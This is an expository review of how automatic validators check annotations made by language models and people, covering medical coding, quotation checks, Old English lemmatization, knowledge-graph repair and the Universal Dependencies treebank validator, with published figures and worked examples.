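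Most of the models almost never invented a code. The researchers suspect this is because the search results put real codes in the prompt, but they did not test this. The search results also accounted for much of the performance. Taking the first result every time, with no language model, gave an F1 of 0.804. The best model, GPT-4.5-preview, reached 0.874, while GPT-4o without search results scored 0.427.

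Most of the remaining wrong answers were real codes assigned to the wrong expressions. In 49% of the remaining wrong answers, the search results included a suitable code but the model chose a different one. In 35%, the expression was too vague to have a code, and in the other 16%, a suitable code existed but the search had not found it. In these last two groups, about half of the errors, the model should have returned an empty answer. Models rarely did so, and some chose a code even for an unintelligible expression.

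A stricter validator could require the code to appear in the search results. Most models would pass that check too, and it would sometimes reject a correct answer because the search had missed the right code but the model had learned it in training.

The benchmark also leaves out much of the difficulty of real coding. ICPC-2 has four codes for chest pain: K01 if it comes from the heart, L04 from muscle or bone, R01 from the respiratory system, and A11 if the source is unspecified. A doctor has to choose the one that fits the patient, but the benchmark contains only short expressions without clinical notes, so it accepts any of the relevant codes. It therefore doesn't measure how often a model would record heart pain for a patient with a strained muscle. A rule that compared codes with the rest of the patient's record could catch some errors, such as a pregnancy code for a man, but all four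 chest-pain codes are possible for almost anyone.

Some of the reference answers were also wrong. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the search returned codes for both recreational use and substance abuse, but the reference accepted only one. De Almeida and colleagues noticed this when they read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had considered both. In another case, the human coders had chosen a general code for risk factors that the search engine's phrase list didn't link to the expression. For ordinary words, a dictionary can serve as the closed list, and a program can send unlisted forms back for another attempt, as in the Old English case in the next section.

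### Searching for quotations

Unlike the list check, a quotation check uses the source text. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used one in a study of AI agents that carried out scientific tasks, such as working out the structure of an unknown molecule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned transcripts of the agents' work into graphs by labelling passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then drawing links between them. A link could record, for example, that a test produced a piece of evidence or that the evidence contradicted a hypothesis. For each label and link, the model had to provide a quotation and the number of the message it came from.

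A program ran three checks on each graph:

- The quotation must occur, character for character, in the cited message.
- Each link must join two items that exist in the graph.
- The relation must be one that the scheme permits between those types of item. "Observes", for example, can only run from a test to evidence.

These are the warnings from the checks and from some automatic corrections:

| Warning | Count | Share |
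|---|---|---|
| Quotation for a link not found word for word | 14,200 | 56.0% |
| Quotation for a label not found word for word | 6,549 | 25.8% |
| Relation not permitted between these types | 2,822 | 11.1% |
| Extra item on a tool's output, removed | 1,237 | 4.9% |
| Type of item corrected | 292 | 1.2% |
| Other corrections | 269 | 1.1% |
| Type or relation not on the list | 0 | 0% |

The last row has a zero because constrained decoding limited the model to the permitted types and relations when it generated the graphs. The model could still produce forbidden combinations of them, because a schema does not follow references from a link to the items it joins. The system deleted those links afterwards.

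Failed quotations account for more than 80% of the warnings, but Ríos-García and colleagues do not report how many quotations the program checked, so the failure rate is unknown. They are also inconsistent about what happened to the failed quotations. They write that these quotations produced a warning and stayed in the data, but also that graphs that failed any check were discarded. If whole graphs were discarded, long transcripts were probably lost most often, because they contain more quotations.

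Some of these failures are probably false alarms. In one published example, the quotation has an ellipsis where the printed transcript has a full stop, so an exact search would reject it even though the meaning is the same. A program could ignore differences in punctuation and spacing, but in chemistry a bracket or hyphen can change the meaning. The later case on argument graphs involves a similar search for exact spans.

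### Why a real quotation may not support its label

Checking a quotation against the transcript confirms that the words are there, but someone still has to decide what they are evidence of. In one transcript, an agent looked at a spectrum and wrote that two signals "suggest two CH₂ groups coupled to each other". Ríos-García and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, which their guidelines define as a candidate explanation, with "This suggests that X might be the solution" as a typical wording. But the guidelines define a judgment as an interpretation of test results that goes beyond repeating them. The agent's sentence fits that definition too, and the quotation would pass the check under either label.

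The choice of label affects the study's findings. A hypothesis with no link to a test counts as an "untested claim", but the sentence would not have counted if the annotator had labelled it as a judgment. Untested claims are one of the main faults the study reports, and 53% of transcripts contained at least one.

The check also misses absent links, because a link the model did not draw has no quotation to check. Ignored evidence, another fault that the study counts, depends on such absences and occurred in 68% of transcripts. In the published example, a tool gave the agent 20 candidate molecules, including the correct one. The annotation has no link from this list to any later hypothesis or judgment, and Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agent guessed at structures without consulting the list.

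That conclusion is questionable, because three messages later the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on candidates with a methyl ester group, then simulated the spectrum of a methyl ester. It seems to have used the list at least a little. The scheme doesn't allow a direct link from evidence to a test, so the annotator could have recorded this use only by adding a hypothesis or judgment between them. A graph can therefore satisfy every rule and still make an agent look more careless than it was. It is unclear how often this happened.

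Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 transcripts and agreed with the model on 95.7% of items. This is good evidence that most of the labels and links in the graphs were reasonable. But the experts judged only items the model had produced, so the figure doesn't measure how many items the model left out.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, found a much lower rate of correct labels in harder tasks. Six models marked factual errors in generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The models listed passages, each with a category and a reason, and most did so under constrained decoding. The researchers judged 216 annotations without knowing which model had made them, and rated 49.5% as correct and another 9.2% as partly correct. They had sampled every category equally, including rare ones,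 so these figures don't measure the models' overall accuracy.

Models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, for example by labelling a contradiction as incoherence. They flagged trivial differences, such as rounded numbers, as misleading. Sometimes they misread the data and marked wind speeds as missing when they were present. In a few cases, they marked a passage as an error but gave a reason why it was right; one reason was that the description "aligns with the data". All of these errors can occur in valid JSON with a permitted category and an exact quotation.

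Human annotators did no better. Kasner and colleagues applied the same procedure to 108 annotations by paid workers who had passed a qualifying test, and rated 45.3% as correct. The correct model annotations had only 24% overlap with the human ones when both the passage and the category had to match. Using the human annotations as the reference would therefore have counted many correct model annotations as errors.

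### Which conventions a rule could state

Better instructions can prevent some of these errors. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, studied the effect of guidelines on three collections of biomedical abstracts. In one, the NCBI Disease corpus, annotators mark every mention of a disease and give it one of four types: SpecificDisease for a particular disease, DiseaseClass for a broader category, Modifier for a disease name that describes another noun, and CompositeMention for phrases such as "breast and ovarian cancer". The model's answer counts only if its boundaries and type exactly match the reference.

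GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.46 on this corpus with a short prompt that listed the types. Adding the human annotators' guidelines raised it to 0.73, and two other models improved by similar amounts. On a collection in which the only types were chemicals and diseases, guidelines raised F1 by only 0.05 to 0.08. This makes sense because the term "disease" needs little explanation, while the line between SpecificDisease and DiseaseClass depends on the project and has to be spelled out in the prompt.

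Kim and colleagues then had the models revise the guidelines. The model annotated ten abstracts, and a program compared the results with the reference and found the most common type of disagreement. The model explained the pattern, turned it into a general rule with exceptions, and added the rule to the guidelines. It then annotated the abstracts again, and the cycle repeated until the score stopped improving.

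In the first round, GPT-5's most frequent error was missing DiseaseClass mentions, often in lists of a patient's features such as "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The new rule required annotators to mark each condition in such a list as DiseaseClass, using the shortest possible span, except for general terms such as "symptoms" and phrases that belong under CompositeMention. The number of missed DiseaseClass mentions fell from seven to one. The model also correctly labelled five mentions of specific diseases that it had previously labelled as modifiers, although the rule did not address them.

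On 100 other abstracts from each collection, the revised guidelines raised overall F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03 over the originals. The improvement was statistically significant on all three collections for Gemini, but not on any for DeepSeek. Ten abstracts are very few to learn conventions from, and a pattern common in them may be rare elsewhere.

A validator could enforce parts of the new convention. It could flag a list in which the model marked two conditions and skipped the third, or a span that began with "the". With a parser, it could also check whether a disease name modified another noun, as in the name of a gene. But to find a list in which the model marked nothing, it would need a way to recognise clinical conditions, such as a medical dictionary. The exceptions would still require judgement.

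In one of the new errors after the revision, GPT-5 wrongly marked a phrase, presumably "copper accumulation", in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver, brain, kidneys, and corneas". The phrase fits the rule's pattern for finding a condition, but the human annotators did not count it as a disease. A validator that applied the rule to every phrase after "characterized by" would raise a false alarm here. Such a rule would be more useful for sending doubtful cases to a person than for rejecting annotations automatically.

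## Dictionary checks and automatic repair: Old English lemmas

When a validator rejects an answer, it can also suggest better ones. This works well when most rejected answers are misspellings of the right ones, as is common in lemmatization. Lemmatizing a text means assigning each word to its dictionary headword, or lemma, so that a search for "go" also finds "went". In Old English, the language of England until about 1100, *com* ("came") belongs under *cuman*, and *bocum*, an inflected form of the word for "book", belongs under *boc*. Spelling varied considerably, and some forms belong to more than one headword. For example, *þa* belongs under *se* when it means "the" or "those", but it is its own headword when it means "then".

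*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) includes Old English lemmatization, the task of finding each word's dictionary form, in dhAIBench, a tool that scores language models on linguistic annotation. The test used 2,846 words from the *Catholic Homilies*, a collection of sermons by the monk Ælfric. For each word, the model received 50 words of context on either side, along with the part of speech and some grammatical information from an existing corpus. Answers had to come from a dictionary, but including all of it in every prompt would have been too expensive, so Tichý and colleagues gave it to a separate validator.

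### How the validator works

After each answer from the model, the validator looks for a match among the headwords with the right part of speech. An answer passes if it matches a headword exactly or differs only in ways the validator treats as equivalent, such as capitalization or the choice between *þ* and *ð*, which scribes used for the same sounds. The validator can change a variant spelling to the standard one without querying the model again.

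If there is no match, the validator looks for headwords with a similar spelling. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. Common variations in Old English spelling, namely alternating vowels, doubled letters, a final *-e* and the prefix *ge-*, count for less than other changes. By default, the validator selects up to 30 headwords within a distance of 1.25. It sends them to the model in a new prompt that repeats the original task, and the model answers again.

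The program finds words that exist, and the model selects the one that fits the sentence. Spelling rules alone seem to do much worse. Tichý and colleagues cite an earlier lemmatizer that used rules and a weighted edit distance, without a language model, and was correct about 72% of the time on another text by Ælfric. The best language model in their test reached 98.74%, although the texts and labelling conventions differed.

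### One word through the check

In *Beowulf*, the phrase *fet and folma* means "feet and hands", and the right lemma for *fet* is *fot*, "foot". Bosworth Toller's Anglo-Saxon Dictionary, from which the validator's word list comes, also gives *fet* as a form of two verbs, *fetian* ("fetch") and *fedan* ("feed"). The validator ignores both verbs if the corpus marks the word as a noun. What happens next depends on the model's answer:

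- *fot* is a noun headword, so it passes.
- *Fot* differs only in its capital letter, so it passes and the validator can change it to *fot*.
- *fote*, another inflected form of the same noun, fails if it is not a headword in the list. Suppose that removing a final *-e* costs 0.25 and exchanging one vowel for another costs 0.5. (These costs are invented.) Then *fot* is at a distance of 0.25, and *fæt*, a noun meaning "vessel", is at 0.75. Both are within the limit, so the model can choose either.
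- *fæt* passes immediately, although it is wrong.

The dictionary also has a short noun entry for *fet* that refers the reader to *fot*. If the validator's list kept such entries, a model that copied *fet* from the text would pass too.

The reference labels also contain the error that the validator cannot detect. In the homilies, they assign three instances of *fet* meaning "feet" to the lemma *fæt*, so a model loses a point for the correct answer, *fot*, and gains one for *fæt*.

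### What the feedback changed

Tichý and colleagues compared the first answers with the final ones in 13 runs. Accuracy rose in every run, with a median gain of 6.54 percentage points. Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, gained the most (12.65 points) but still had lower final accuracy than the other models.

Macro F1 rose by a median of 20.47 points. This measure averages the F1 scores of all labels, so a lemma that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a hundred times. An invented lemma also counts as a label, and it scores 0 because it never matches the reference. Suppose a text has 90 instances of *se*, five of *boc* and five of *fot*, and a model gets all but two right, writing *bocu* once for *boc* and *fote* once for *fot*. Its accuracy is 98%. The F1 scores are 1 for *se*, 0.89 each for *boc* and *fot*, and 0 each for the two invented lemmas, so macro F1 is only 56%. Correcting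 the two words raises accuracy by 2 points and macro F1 by 44. The gain in accuracy is a better guide to how many words the validator improved.

Across the 13 runs, the models made 36,998 predictions, and the validator changed or queried 3,418 of them (9.2%). Tichý and colleagues report the results for all interventions and for those that only normalized the spelling. The figures marked "derived" follow by subtraction:

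| | Spelling normalized only | Retried | All interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 560 | 2,155 (derived) | 2,715 |
| Right answer became wrong | 1 | 219 (derived) | 220 |
| No change in correctness | 2 (derived) | 481 (derived) | 483 (derived) |
| Total | 563 | 2,855 | 3,418 |

Normalization had almost no side effects, since it replaces one spelling of a word with another. Most of those 560 answers were presumably the right word in a spelling that did not match the reference. Retries are riskier because the model can choose a different word, but they corrected about ten answers for every one they spoiled.

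The validator helps here because many of the wrong answers were not headwords. Unlike the models in the medical coding study, which had real codes in the prompt, a model here has to produce the headword's exact spelling from memory. An invented headword is also a good clue to the real one because the spellings are similar, as with *fote* and *fot*, whereas a wrong topic label such as "sport" does not resemble the right one, "business".

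It is less clear how much of the gain came from the dictionary, because Tichý and colleagues did not test a second attempt without the list of candidates. Some models might have corrected their answers if prompted again without it.

Some of the 481 retries that made no difference to the score probably replaced an invented word, which the validator can detect, with a real but wrong headword that passes the check. Together with the 219 spoiled answers, this means that between 219 and 700 of the 2,855 retries (8–25%, derived) ended in an error the validator cannot detect. The published totals do not allow a narrower estimate, because some of the 481 may have been right both before and after the retry. A project that records which answers it retried can at least send those to a person for review.

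### When the right answer is not in the dictionary

The validator's word list lacks some of the reference lemmas, including *mann* ("person"), *menniscnes* ("humanity") and *gescyldan* ("protect"). It gives others the wrong part of speech. It has no entry for *se* as a determiner, the class that includes "the", and it has *swilce* as an adverb, although the corpus also uses that word as a preposition.

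Suppose a model correctly answers *gescyldan*. The validator finds no such headword and suggests similar ones, perhaps including *scyldan*, the same verb without its prefix. None of the suggestions is right, so a model that follows the feedback has to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A more capable model won't necessarily avoid this error, because it may be better at following the feedback.

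Gaps like these probably caused some of the 220 spoiled answers, but Tichý and colleagues do not break the number down by cause. Spelling conventions may also have played a part. If the validator led a model to change *mann* to *man*, the answer would still identify the right word but would no longer match the reference. The dictionary also contains pairs of alternative spellings, such as *self* and *sylf*, so an answer can pass the check and still be marked wrong because the reference uses the other spelling.

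A project can find many of these gaps in advance by running the validator on the reference labels, as the builders of the Prague treebanks ran their checks on the finished corpus. Each rejection is either a false alarm or a mistake in the reference. The feedback could also let the model keep its original answer if none of the candidates fits. This would save some correct answers but also let some invented words through.

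### Replacing a label with its nearest neighbour

In the study of personal data in web traffic, the software repairs invalid labels automatically without querying the model again. It finds the most similar permitted label by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

This is a sensible way to change "Date of Birth" to "Date of birth", and *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* describes such small variations as frequent. But the software compares only the names of the labels, without using the web traffic. One of the study's lists contains both "Health insurance number" and "Insurance policy number". Suppose a model finds the number of a car insurance policy and labels it "Insurance number". If the software changes this to "Health insurance number", a label that the check would have rejected becomes a valid label with the wrong meaning. The software would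 make the same change to every other "Insurance number", so the error would be systematic. The Old English validator at least gives the model another chance to read the context.

The study did not measure how often this happened, nor does it report how many labels the software replaced or how many of the replacements were right. It tested the whole system on synthetic web requests with three lists of labels, and every tested version included the automatic replacement. F1 reached up to 0.94 and 0.97 on the two more concrete lists when both the label and the quoted value had to match the reference exactly. With scores that high, the replacements are unlikely to have caused widespread errors on those two lists, but a large share of them could still have been wrong if the software made few.

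The study did measure the effect of a different repair step, in which the same language model reviewed its own annotations. The review fixed some errors but introduced others, and exact-match F1 fell in all six comparisons, by at most 0.007.

### Repairing a knowledge graph until it passes

A repair can also involve several linked facts. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a standard way to write rules about such graphs. Each rule selects items in the graph and sets conditions, called a shape, that they must meet. A shape can require a minimum number of links, restrict the type of item at the other end, or follow a chain of links, which JSON Schema cannot do.

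Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026), in *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models*, used SHACL in a repair loop. Their graph describes machine-learning models that predict the properties of materials. A language model extracted each model's details from a scientific article and a data file, with a quotation or reference as evidence, and converted them into triples. A program then checked the triples against the shapes. If any failed, a language model received the error report, the graph and the original sources, and corrected the graph. The loop continued until there were no violations. The finished graph covers 49 model versions from 31 families.

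One shape required every pre-training run, the first stage of a model's training, to have at least one dataset. The entry for a model called AlchemBERT had none, so the language model added this triple:

`alchembert_pretraining usesDataset mp_2022`

The graph then passed, but the shape only counts datasets, so it would have accepted any other dataset too. The graph would also have passed if the language model had deleted the pre-training run, because the rule would have had nothing left to apply to. If an article does not name its dataset, the loop pushes the model to invent one, as a required field does in a JSON schema. A wrong repair replaces an obvious gap with an error that looks like any other fact.

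Beer and colleagues acknowledge that passing the shapes does not show that the facts are right. They did not measure how many repairs were wrong, because they considered building a reference graph by hand too much work. Individual facts can be checked against the quotations, but the loop does not do this automatically.

### How often a valid repair is the right one

When there is no reference repair to compare against, researchers can damage a valid graph on purpose, so that the right repair is known. In *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems*, Lin and Fierro (2025) introduced one violation at a time into valid graphs about buildings, a fictional university and units of measurement. They then asked four language models, accessed in January 2025, to repair the damage. On average, 87.95% of the repairs produced a valid graph, but only 52.41% restored the original. These averages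 imply that about 40% of the valid repairs left the graph different from the original.

Many violations have more than one valid repair. In an example from Lin and Fierro, a rule requires paper submissions to end before reviewing starts, but a conference schedule has submissions ending on 10 October and reviewing starting on 8 October. An organiser could postpone the reviews or shorten the submission period. Both repairs satisfy the rule, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

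Choosing the smallest repair does not solve this problem. On the building graphs, Lin and Fierro also tested a logic program that searched for the repair with the fewest changes. It produced a valid graph in 97.22% of cases, compared with an average of 90.49% for the language models, but it restored the original graph in only 32.64%, compared with 62.67% for the models. This was partly because the program used the first of several equally small repairs. It also could not reconnect an item that had lost its link to the rest of the graph, so it sometimes created a new item instead.

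A newer system almost always produced valid graphs, but its repairs often differed from the changes that would have restored the originals. In *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair*, Lin, Fierro and colleagues (2026) introduced several violations at once into graphs of two buildings' heating and ventilation systems. A language model repaired related violations together, and the program rechecked the whole graph after each repair. Only 17 of 2,400 runs failed to produce a valid graph. But when the model had no access to outside documents, its changes had an F1 score between 0.488 and 0.663 on the six sets of tests, measured against the changes that would have restored the original.

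One shape in Lin and colleagues' examples requires each heating zone to connect to exactly one air-handling unit. If the connection is missing, adding one link between the two makes the graph valid. But the building's equipment schedule lists a box between them that controls airflow. The correct repair must add the box and its connections, so it needs information that is in neither the graph nor the rules.

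In one building, access to such documents raised the median F1 by 0.357 on violations about facts that engineering documents usually record, such as what a sensor measures, but lowered it by 0.126 on violations about the graph's internal structure. In one of the latter cases, the link between a damper and its connection point was missing. Without the documents, the model searched the graph for "Damper 14" and found the existing connection point. With them, it read about a return-air duct, searched for that instead, found nothing and created a duplicate connection point. Only 6 of 960 runs across both buildings, with and without documents, failed to produce a valid graph, so the validity rate barely reflected these differences.

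## The Universal Dependencies validator

Universal Dependencies (UD) is an international project that annotates the grammar of many languages under one set of guidelines. Its contributors build treebanks, which are collections of sentences with syntax trees. The May 2026 release contains about 2.3 million sentences (Universal Dependencies, 2026), and the release before it had 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). A new treebank must pass an official validator before publication. The validator's rules cover much more of the guidelines than a schema or a list of labels would. People made or corrected many of the trees, so UD also shows which errors both people and formal checks miss.

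### The ten-column format

UD has 17 word classes, such as NOUN, VERB, PRON (pronoun) and DET (determiner, which includes "the" and "every"), and 37 universal relations between words. A UD file has one line for each word, with ten columns. Here is an invented example, "Sam drank his coffee."

```
ID  FORM    LEMMA   UPOS   XPOS  FEATS  HEAD  DEPREL     DEPS  MISC
1   Sam     Sam     PROPN  NNP   _      2     nsubj      _     _
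2   drank   drink   VERB   VBD   _      0     root       _     _
3   his     his     PRON   PRP$  _      4     nmod:poss  _     _
4   coffee  coffee  NOUN   NN    _      2     obj        _     SpaceAfter=No
5   .       .       PUNCT  .     _      2     punct      _     _
```

UPOS is the universal word class, and XPOS is a tag from another system, here the Penn Treebank's. FEATS can hold grammatical details such as tense and number. HEAD gives the number of the word's head, or 0 for the root, and DEPREL names the relation between them. DEPS can hold a second analysis with extra links, and MISC holds anything else, here the fact that no space follows "coffee". An underscore means the value is unspecified. In a real file, tabs separate the columns, there is no header row, and comment lines above the sentence give its identifier and text.

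The root of the tree is "drank", with "Sam" as its subject (nsubj) and "coffee" as its object (obj). "His" depends on "coffee" through the relation nmod:poss. The general relation nmod is for a noun or pronoun that modifies a noun, and poss marks a subtype for possessives.

### Five levels of rules

Ginter and Pyysalo wrote the first version of the validator, a Python program called *validate.py*, in 2015. Universal Dependencies' *UD Validation since release 2.5* sorts the validator's tests into levels, and small changes to the sentence about Sam can make it fail at each level.

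Level 1 checks the file format. If an annotator types a space instead of the tab before PRON, the third line has nine columns. The validator reports that it expected ten and does not check what the columns contain. Level 1 also finds faults that are invisible on screen, such as an "é" stored as an "e" plus a separate accent. It does not check the labels, so a file full of invented word classes can pass.

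At level 2, every word needs one of the 17 classes, a head and one of the 37 relations, and the links must form a tree with a single root. If the annotator changes the head of "coffee" from 2 to 3, "his" and "coffee" depend on each other and form a cycle that never reaches the root. The validator follows the links and rejects the sentence.

Level 3 contains rules that follow from the guidelines for all languages. Many of them test whether a word's class fits its relation. School grammars often call "his" a possessive adjective, so an annotator might tag it ADJ and label it det, the relation for determiners. Both labels are on the lists and the tree is well formed, but the validator accepts det only on words tagged DET or PRON. The first level-3 rule concerned the direction of relations. In "tea and coffee", UD makes the first item the head by convention, so "coffee" must depend on "tea".

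Relations and features can also have forms that only some languages use, and level 4 checks these against a list for the language. The relation `nmod:owner` passes level 2 because `nmod` is universal and the subtype has the right format, but it fails level 4 because it is not on the English list. An old Universal Dependencies validation report shows a simpler error in a Bambara treebank, where the feature `ASpect=Perf` should have a lower-case "s".

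Level 5 covers other language-specific rules, mainly lists of the words that can be auxiliary verbs. If an annotator tags "kept" as AUX in "Sam kept drinking", the validator reports an error because "keep" is not on the English list.

The quality of these lists depends on the people who maintain them. Universal Dependencies' *Specification of v1-to-v2 conversion and validation*, an old planning page, says that people sometimes got round the validator by adding a forbidden label to the permitted ones. One earlier version of the validator listed 14 auxiliaries for English and 32 for Portuguese, including *agredir*, "to assault". In a comment beside the Portuguese list, a developer doubted that all of them were auxiliaries. Maintainers now have to register each auxiliary with an explanation and an example, according to Universal Dependencies' *Validation*, and the registration page shows them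 what related languages have listed.

### Rules with exceptions

UD's developers drafted a rule that allowed only nouns and similar words in relations such as subject and object. They left it switched off because a sentence can be about a word itself, and that word can be of any type. For example, the subject of "'Drink' has five letters" is a verb.

When a rule has legitimate exceptions but a violation is still probably a mistake, the validator can issue a warning instead of an error. A treebank with warnings still counts as valid. This avoids rejecting correct trees, but real errors remain unless someone reads the warnings.

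The alternative is to write the exceptions into the rule. Determiners normally have no dependents in UD, and in September 2024 the validator began enforcing this. Universal Dependencies' *Can Determiners Have Children in the Tree Structure?* reports that the new test found problems in over 200 treebanks. Some were not mistakes, since the guidelines let "not" depend on "every" in phrases like "not every linguist". The validator has no list of such modifiers for each language, so it exempts whole relations, which may also let some wrong adverbials through.

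An exception for one language can hide errors in another. Classical Armenian can repeat a preposition before a demonstrative, and a contributor asked for the validator to allow this. Applying the same exception to every language would have hidden a mistake in a Chinese treebank, where 她的 ("her", literally "of her") was labeled det instead of nmod.

A false alarm can also make an annotation worse. In *Validator support for ExtPos in checking external deprels* (2024), the contributor nschneid described an English sentence whose writer had left the "to" out of "due to". "Due" was acting as a preposition, so its correct relation was case, but the validator rejected this because the word was tagged ADJ. nschneid temporarily changed the relation to amod, which is for adjectives that modify nouns. The validator accepted this relation although it was wrong.

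About two weeks later, the maintainer changed the test to use ExtPos, a feature that records which word class a phrase such as "due to" behaves like. This removed the false alarm and exposed 21 errors in four French and Portuguese treebanks. The maintainer then tightened several related tests, and one of them began to reject "regarding" and "given" when they were used as prepositions but classed as VERB. nschneid pointed out that the guidelines explicitly allowed this combination. The maintainer had expected annotators to add ExtPos to such words, and offered to reverse the change.

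### Old treebanks and new tests

A treebank that passed all the tests when it was released can stay in later UD releases as a "legacy" treebank, even if it fails tests added later. Otherwise, UD would lose many old treebanks whose maintainers have moved on. Maintainers can fix the errors gradually, but once they have removed all errors of one type, they may not reintroduce that type. If they add new errors while editing and don't fix them in time, UD publishes the previous version again.

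The rules page sets no deadline for these repairs while the guidelines stay on the same major version, but in the ExtPos discussion the maintainer gave newly failing treebanks four years.

New tests usually enforce existing guidelines that no program had checked before. A treebank with a wrongly attached determiner could therefore be valid in August 2024 and invalid in October without any change to the file, so "valid UD" means little without the validator's version, the level, the language setting and the date of the word lists. Two runs on the same day can also give different results, because a local copy of the validator may have older word lists than UD's server. Universal Dependencies warns maintainers that a local "PASSED" is not enough and that the online report must show "VALID".

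### Writing rules for one treebank

UD has reserved a sixth level for the requirements of individual treebanks but lists no tests for it. A project can write its own, as Zeldes, Ordan and colleagues (2022) did in *A Second Wave of UD Hebrew Treebanking and Cross-Domain Parsing*. Six annotators produced trees for 5,039 sentences from the Hebrew Wikipedia. Zeldes and colleagues found the official language-specific tests too limited, so they built a validator called grewv on top of Grew, a program that searches graphs for patterns.

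Each rule has a short name, a pattern, a message and a severity. One rule concerns the relation cc, which links a word such as "and" to the item it introduces. In "tea and coffee", "and" depends on "coffee", and "coffee" depends on "tea" through the relation conj. Without an exception for the Hebrew equivalent of "both ... and", the pattern looks like this:

```
pattern { X -[cc]-> Y }
without { * -[conj|root|parataxis]-> X }
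```

The first line finds any word X with a dependent Y linked by cc. The second discards the match if X is attached as conj, root, or parataxis (a clause placed loosely beside another). Root and parataxis are presumably exempt because a sentence or clause can begin with "and". If an annotator mistakenly attaches "and" to "tea", and "tea" is the object of a verb, the pattern matches and the message includes the numbers of both words.

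This rule has severity "error", and annotators cannot mark a tree as final until they have fixed all its errors. They can dismiss a warning after looking at the tree. The official package, *udtools 0.2.9* by Ginter, Pyysalo and colleagues (2026), also lets projects add their own tests, which they must write in Python. Its documentation suggests a test that requires every personal pronoun to have a value for the feature Person.

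Zeldes and colleagues allowed for errors in the rules themselves. Annotators proposed and discussed rule changes on a mailing list. For each change, a program tested the rule on example trees that should pass and others that should fail, and an annotator inspected a random sample of the results. If the sample contained only flagged trees, it could reveal false alarms but not missed errors, so the examples that should fail were a useful addition.

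When a rule changed, the system also searched for "stale" trees, finished ones that had passed the old rules but failed the new ones. Annotators corrected these in batches. This is stricter than UD's legacy policy, and easier to manage with one team and 5,039 sentences than with hundreds of independent projects. The older Hebrew treebank, made from newspaper articles from 1990–91, had been invalid since 2018, although researchers still used it as the standard test for Hebrew parsers. Zeldes and colleagues corrected thousands of its errors and released a valid version.

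It isn't clear how much the rules improved the new treebank. Two annotators independently analysed about 440 of the sentences, and their agreement on heads was 95.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level. That was before they ran the validator, and there is no matching figure from afterwards. In the Prague experiment by Mikulová and colleagues, rules alone made no significant improvement.

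### Two English treebanks that disagree

Two treebanks can both pass the validator and still analyse the same phrase differently. Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, compared the two largest English UD treebanks. The English Web Treebank (EWT) began as phrase-structure trees, which a program converted to dependency trees. Annotators built the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) as dependency trees from the start, but under an older scheme. The maintainers of both, including Zeldes and Schneider, have been trying to make the two consistent.

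The study used parsers as measuring instruments. Zeldes and Schneider trained the same type of parser on each corpus in six successive UD releases, and tested each parser on both corpora. If the two corpora followed the same conventions, a parser trained on one should do fairly well on the other. GUM grows every year, so they used only documents that were already in the first of the six releases. The figures are the percentage of words with both the right head and the right relation, averaged over three runs:

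| Trained on | Tested on | Release 2.6 | Release 2.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | EWT | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| GUM | EWT | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| GUM | GUM | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| EWT | GUM | 83.9 | 84.7 |

All four scores rose, and Zeldes and Schneider conclude that the corpora are moving closer. The evidence is stronger on EWT's texts, where the gap between the parser trained on GUM and the one trained on EWT shrank from 8.5 to 6.6 points. On GUM's texts the gap grew slightly, from 4.0 to 4.7, because the parser trained on GUM improved faster. Training on both corpora still gave slightly lower scores than training on the matching corpus alone, reaching at most 90.6 on EWT and 89.1 on GUM.

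Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the kinds of text, and some is ordinary parsing error. The parsers most often confused nmod with obl, the relation for a phrase that modifies a verb. In "eat a pizza with a fork", "with a fork" modifies "eat", while in "eat a pizza with anchovies", "with anchovies" modifies "pizza". The word classes are the same in both sentences, so the wrong tree for one has the same form as the right tree for the other. A rule about word classes and tree shape therefore cannot tell the wrong tree from the right one.

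Other differences came from the annotation. In "Page 3", EWT labelled the number as nummod. GUM used nummod only for counting, as in "3 pages", and labelled the number in "Page 3" as dep, a relation for unclear cases. In "Hong Kong", EWT made "Kong" the head and labelled "Hong" as compound, while GUM made "Hong" the head and labelled "Kong" as flat. The validator accepts both versions of each phrase. It allows nummod on numerals and doesn't restrict dep to any part of speech. It requires flat to run from left to right, as it does in GUM, but lets compound run in either direction. It also checks one treebank at a time, so it can't compare the two versions of "Hong Kong".

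### What validation found in children's speech

The validator found many errors when Yang, Ju and colleagues (2025) assembled *UD-English-CHILDES*, a treebank of conversations between 11 children and their caregivers. It has more than 48,000 sentences from three earlier projects, which had followed different conventions. People had already corrected the trees by hand, but for two of the projects a program had supplied the word classes. Yang and colleagues ran every sentence through the validator, and three graduate students in linguistics fixed the ones that failed. The team made about 8,000 corrections in total.

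These were the five most common linguistic problems, along with the rules that would flag them:

| Problem | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Particle labelled as an adverbial | "up" in "get up", with the class ADP (preposition) and the relation advmod | advmod does not accept ADP |
| Auxiliary with the wrong class or lemma | "'s" with the lemma "'s" instead of "be" | An auxiliary's lemma must be on the list |
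| Word tagged as punctuation | "dat" in "OK Adam ride dat" | PUNCT requires the relation punct |
| Determiner tagged as a name | "de", a child's "the", as PROPN | det requires DET or PRON |
| Function word with dependents | A preposition with a word attached to it | Most function words have no dependents |

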